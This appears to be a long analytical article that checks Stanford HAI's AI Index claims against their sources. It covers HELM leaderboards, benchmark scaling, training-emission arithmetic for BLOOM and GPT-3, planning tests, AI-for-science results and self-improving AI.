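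HELM later became a family of leaderboards. Its two flagships are HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety, according to a copy of the project's description at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists five tests in HELM Capabilities, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Researchers have also used the HELM software to test image generators, audio models and medical models.

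The method of combining scores also changed. Two leaderboards from Stanford CRFM (2025), one for long documents and one for Arabic, report a plain average. Adding a weak model can no longer reverse the order of two others, but tests with a wider range of scores have more influence on the average, which the HELM team had wanted to avoid. On the long-document leaderboard, scores for summarizing novels ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. With five tests, the summarizing test can separate two models by at most 0.013 in the average, and the question-answering test by 0.07. The summarizing test has little influence on the ranking because its scoring rule produces a narrow range of values.

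HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after its launch. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the software when they have time and can still add notable models to it. The leaderboards remain online, but CRFM will add no new results to them, so they can no longer show which of the latest models is best.

### Many tasks outlasted many metrics

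Researchers adopted testing on many tasks more fully than using many metrics. BIG-Bench Hard, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and HELM Lite kept a wide range of tasks but mainly reported accuracy. CRFM's page for the software, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists measures of efficiency, bias and toxicity, but the flagship leaderboards cover capabilities and safety separately.

That separation gives up measuring accuracy and harm on the same scenarios, which the original HELM team considered essential because it makes the trade-offs between the two visible. In 2023, Parli asked whether new benchmarks could show how accuracy trades off against bias or toxicity. Safety now often appears as one more task. The Arabic leaderboard, for example, averages a safety test with its six other benchmarks.

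Some of the cuts were sensible. If robustness and fairness scores nearly always follow accuracy, running thousands of extra questions to measure them adds little, although the 530-billion-parameter model's sharp drop on altered inputs shows that testers can miss failures without them. Losing calibration is more serious because its relationship with accuracy varied between scenarios, so accuracy scores can't replace it. The team dropped it because they could no longer get the data from the models' developers.

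### Putting different tests on one scale

Another way to keep many tasks useful is to combine old and new tests statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Most of its authors work at the research group Epoch AI, and Google DeepMind funded the project.

They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

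score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores.

The method shows how a saturated test can hide progress. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for the first GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, an easier test whose difficulty they set to 0 and slope to 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a gap of 10 points. On an imaginary test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%, a gap of 26 points for the same difference in capability.

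Only about a fifth of possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, close to the 17.9% coverage the HELM team found in 2022. The HELM team filled the gaps by running the missing tests. Ho and colleagues instead infer how models compare from the tests each model shares with others. This requires far less testing, but any differences in how the original testers prompted the models carry over into the comparisons. In 2025, CRFM tried a related method to reduce the amount of testing HELM requires. Its researchers estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions, then chose the most informative ones for each new model rather than using a fixed set.

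On this combined scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well so far. They also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model, since two models with the same overall capability can be good at different things. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

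## Emissions, generative models and AI for science: the chapter's other claims

HAI based its claims about carbon, planning and science on other people's papers, so checking them means reading those papers. The carbon figures are the easiest to check because each is the product of three numbers. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) compiled the table that HAI used.

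### Energy, overhead and the grid

The usual estimate for a training run is

emissions = energy used by the computers × PUE × grid carbon intensity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20%. Grid carbon intensity is the grams of CO2 equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

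BLOOM is an open language model that an international group of researchers trained in France. Training took about 1.08 million GPU-hours at up to 400 watts per GPU, or 433 MWh. At 57 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh, that energy use corresponds to 24.7 tonnes of emissions. The total rises to about 30 tonnes after including data center overhead, such as cooling, at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2.

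The same steps don't work for GPT-3. Its 1,287 MWh times 429 g/kWh already gives 552 tonnes, the table's figure with PUE included:

| Model | Energy (MWh) | Grid (g/kWh) | Energy × grid (tonnes) | Table, without PUE | Table, with PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 429 | 552 | 502 | 552 |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 330 | 352 | 352 | 380 |
| OPT | 324 | 231 | 75 | 70 | 76.3 |
| BLOOM | 433 | 57 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

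The GPT-3 estimate comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), whose energy formula includes PUE. Luccioni and colleagues evidently divided the 552 tonnes by 1.1 to get 502 but left the energy figure unchanged. The two emissions columns are therefore comparable for GPT-3 and BLOOM, but the energy column isn't. In the OPT row, 324 times 231 gives 75 tonnes rather than 70. With PUE, OPT should come to about 82 tonnes, which is the figure in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later family of models. HAI copied the table unchanged but warned that accounting methods differ.

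With PUE included, GPT-3 emitted 18.6 times as much carbon as BLOOM. (HAI's 20.1 uses the rounded figures without PUE.) GPT-3 used 2.5 times as much energy, but most of the difference came from its grid, which emitted 7.5 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour. On that grid, BLOOM would have emitted about 223 tonnes instead of 30. The figure for GPT-3's grid, 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, is the same as the US average in Patterson and colleagues' paper, so the electricity GPT-3 actually used may have been cleaner or dirtier.

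The *LLaMA* paper removes the effect of location by assuming the same grid carbon intensity, 385 g/kWh, for every model. BLOOM's emissions then rise from 27 tonnes to about 182 and OPT's from 82 to about 137, which reverses their order. HAI's ranking therefore depends heavily on where the developers trained their models.

The 25 tonnes for BLOOM also cover only the GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues added 14.6 tonnes for running the rest of the cluster and 11.2 for manufacturing the equipment, for a total of 50.5. HAI left this total out, although it is in the paper's abstract. The total may be a little high because the researchers assumed that every GPU drew its maximum power. They measured the whole cluster at about 200 kilowatts during training, which over roughly 2,820 hours comes to 564 MWh, or 32 tonnes, compared with the 39 they got by adding the GPU and idle figures. Smaller models and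 other experiments during the project emitted more than the final run.

### Twenty-five flights

In the highlights, HAI wrote that training BLOOM emitted 25 times as much carbon as one passenger's one-way flight from New York to San Francisco. In the body of the chapter, HAI gave the same multiple for a round trip.

The flight figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which gives 1,984 pounds for a New York–San Francisco trip and marks it with a two-way arrow. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) also treats the figure as a round trip, equating its model's 31.73 metric tons with 35 such trips. So the body of the chapter is right about the trip and the highlight is wrong.

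HAI also made a mistake with the units. It divided Strubell and colleagues' pounds by 2,000, which gives US short tons, and put the results on a chart labeled in tonnes:

| Comparison | Pounds in the source | HAI's chart | Metric tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, one passenger | 1,984 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average person, one year | 11,023 | 5.51 | 5.00 |
| Average American, one year | 36,156 | 18.08 | 16.40 |
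| Car with fuel, lifetime | 126,000 | 63 | 57.15 |

After the correction, BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes equal the emissions from about 27 round trips, or 55 one-way flights. The unit error is only about 10%, less than the uncertainty about the flight's emissions. Patterson and colleagues estimate 1.2 tonnes per round trip, which would make BLOOM's total equal to 21 round trips.

Other publications have repeated figures like these. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* cites, as one example, a claim by the news site Truthout that GPT-3 emitted as much as eight cars do in their lifetimes. HAI's chart lists 502 tonnes for GPT-3 and 63 for a car, a ratio of almost exactly eight. With metric units and PUE, the ratio is closer to ten, so Truthout's figure probably comes from HAI's chart. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reprints Luccioni and colleagues' table, including the faulty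 OPT row. It also equates 3,088 tonnes for GPT-4 with 617 years of an average person's emissions at 4.7 tonnes a year, but 3,088 divided by 4.7 is 657.

Masley objects that such comparisons make the emissions from training look unreasonably large. The criticism is fair for the flight comparison, because a plane seat serves one passenger while a model can serve millions. BLOOM's 25 tonnes would be 25 grams per person if spread over a million users.

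### An energy saving in the wrong building

To show that AI can also help the environment, HAI cited BCOOLER, a DeepMind system that saved 12.7% of the energy used for cooling in a three-month trial. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that BCOOLER was tested on a university campus and in a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. HAI mistakenly wrote that the trial was about cooling Google's data centers, which were the site of earlier work.

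Every five minutes, BCOOLER evaluates about 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures. Neural networks predict the energy use and side effects of each combination. The system discards combinations likely to break the building managers' rules and usually picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. To test it fairly, the team alternated it daily with the existing controller and compared hours with similar weather and demand.

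The savings were about 9% on the campus and 13% in the complex, and HAI charted only the higher figure. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. But the team had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so BCOOLER might save more in an ordinary building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. HAI gave the saving only as a percentage, so readers can't compare it with the emissions from training.

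### Training, everyday use and data centers since 2023

Emissions estimates for newer models are far higher, and they are less certain because developers publish less about these models. *The environmental impact of ICT* gives 3,088 tonnes for GPT-4. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* reports that HAI's 2025 edition gives 5,184 tons for GPT-4 and 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates about 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, nearly five times the lowest estimate.

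The method in that last paper gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, higher than the published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumes a different location and electricity mix. This is close to the 223 tonnes calculated above for BLOOM on GPT-3's grid. Outsiders have no good way to correct such an error when a developer keeps a model's location secret.

In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons, over 2,000 times BLOOM's figure. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 154,000 tons from 310 GWh of electricity. That estimate is higher partly because xAI relied largely on gas turbines at the site.

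The 2023 chapter gave no figures for emissions from everyday use. Luccioni and colleagues had measured these on a small scale by running BLOOM for 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests. It used about 4 watt-hours per request and emitted about 19 kg a day, so matching the emissions from its training would have taken three and a half years. Around three quarters of the energy went to keeping the model in memory. A busier service would use less energy per request but handle far more requests.

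HAI's 2026 figures for everyday use contain another error. The report says that answering a year of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people need to drink, but Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says 1.2 million. The lower figure agrees with *How Hungry is AI?*, a 2025 study by Jegham and colleagues. Quartz repeated the higher figure.

HAI also reported that AI data centers had reached 29.6 GW of power capacity, about equal to New York State's peak demand. At full power all year, they would use about 259,000 GWh. Even by Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 used around 0.1% of that, so single training runs are now a poor guide to AI's total footprint.

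### Pictures, short videos and false answers

The chapter's claims about generative AI were mostly sound for 2022, but the evidence was thin. HAI reported that Google's Imagen had the best score among recent image generators, 7.27 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. The score measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, but not whether each picture matches its prompt. Developers now often compare image generators by asking people to choose between two pictures made from the same prompt.

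HAI added in a footnote that video generators could produce only a few seconds. That was true of Meta's Make-A-Video, which had the top score, but Google had shown its Phenaki model, which HAI mentioned on the same page, making a video of about two minutes from a series of prompts. In February 2024 OpenAI's Sora produced much more realistic videos of up to a minute. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress* lists coherent, realistic video among the weaknesses that HAI still found in 2026.

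To show how language models had improved, HAI asked three of them about Theodore Roosevelt's presidency. GPT-2 wrote gibberish, GPT-3 credited him with Franklin Roosevelt's achievements, and ChatGPT made one mistake, about the Grand Canyon. But HAI used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the largest, and a GPT-3 model that was also not the largest. This exaggerates the progress between generations, and one question is too few to measure how often any model gives false answers.

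OpenAI published a better measurement in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time but wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it is less reliable.

### Planning with blocks

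HAI's claim that language models struggle with planning is based on an early version of *PlanBench* (2022), in which a model must work out how to rearrange colored blocks. When asked for a plan, BLOOM succeeded on 0.5% of problems, GPT-3 on 0.6% and Instruct-GPT3, a version trained to follow instructions, on 5%. The problems were not hard, since most needed eight steps or fewer and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human baseline of 78%. The models did far better when they only had to recognize the same goal in a different form, and GPT-3 reached 77.4% on one such task.

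In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran the test on later models. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems, Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, solved 97.8%. When the researchers disguised the same problems by replacing the familiar words, Llama's score fell to 0.8% and o1-preview's to 52.8%, which suggests that the earlier models depended heavily on familiar wording.

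On block puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's accuracy fell to 23.6%. It identified impossible goals only 27% of the time and more often produced a full, useless plan. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and was expensive to run.

Those scores date from September 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The AI Track reports that HAI still counted multi-step planning as a weakness in its 2026 edition. But in November 2026 the evaluator METR found that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Most of these are software tasks with checkable answers, and they are far longer than anything in the blocks test.

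### The "best new scientist"

HAI titled its highlight on science "The world's best new scientist … AI?" All four examples in it were specialized systems applied to problems that people had chosen and set up.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor found a method that needs only 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. HAI obscured this limit by writing "over the integers [0,1]". For ordinary integers, AlphaTensor only matched the record, as HAI correctly reported. In May 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and revise programs, found a method with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers.

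HAI undersold the fusion work by writing in its timeline that DeepMind "simulated optimal tokamak management". A tokamak is a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The researchers trained their controller in a simulator and then used it to control the magnets of a real tokamak in Switzerland. The controller held the plasma in a range of shapes, which is useful for fusion research, but the experiment did not produce fusion power. In 2024 Seo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a similar controller had steered plasma in an American tokamak away from a type of instability that can end a fusion experiment.

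The chapter's account of Nvidia's circuit-design system is nearly right. The system designed a 64-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers. It was 25% smaller than a standard tool's version and just as fast. HAI wrote that Nvidia's Hopper chips have over 13,000 such circuits, but Nvidia had said nearly 13,000. These circuits are a small part of a chip with 80 billion transistors. Nvidia researchers later reported in *CircuitVAE* (2024) that a different search method typically found smaller and faster 64-bit adders with less than half as many trials.

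The antibody claim needed the most caution. HAI listed AI-designed antibodies among the achievements of 2022, but the claim rests on a January 2023 preprint from the company Absci. The researchers started from trastuzumab, a cancer drug, and used AI to redesign parts of it that bind to its target. They screened over 400,000 designs, examined 421 that bound, and found three that bound more tightly than the original. HAI called the antibodies "robust" without explaining in what way, and tight binding in a laboratory doesn't show that an antibody would work as a drug. Bennett and colleagues at the University of Washington have since designed antibodies for chosen sites on a target and confirmed with electron microscopy that some bind as intended.

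By late 2026 HAI's headline was much easier to defend, at least in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. AlphaTensor had searched for better answers to a question with a ready-made score, but this proof needed a new argument, and it was in a form that a computer could check within a day. Fusion controllers and antibodies still need experiments, which limits how quickly similar abilities can produce results there.

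### AI that improves AI

HAI also predicted that "self-improving AI learning will accelerate AI progress", citing Nvidia's circuits and Google's work on PaLM. Google's researchers had PaLM answer each question many times, kept the reasoning that led to the most common answer, and trained PaLM on it. Its score on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. PaLM improved by training on its own output, but neither example tested whether an improved model makes the next improvement faster or larger, which accelerating progress would require.

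AlphaEvolve came closer in 2025, when it sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, the family it runs on. This cut the models' total training time by 1%.

The 2026 evidence is much stronger. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. AI research depends on these skills, so HAI's prediction now has direct support. The results don't show how much faster research becomes, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments and still have to decide which ones are worth running.
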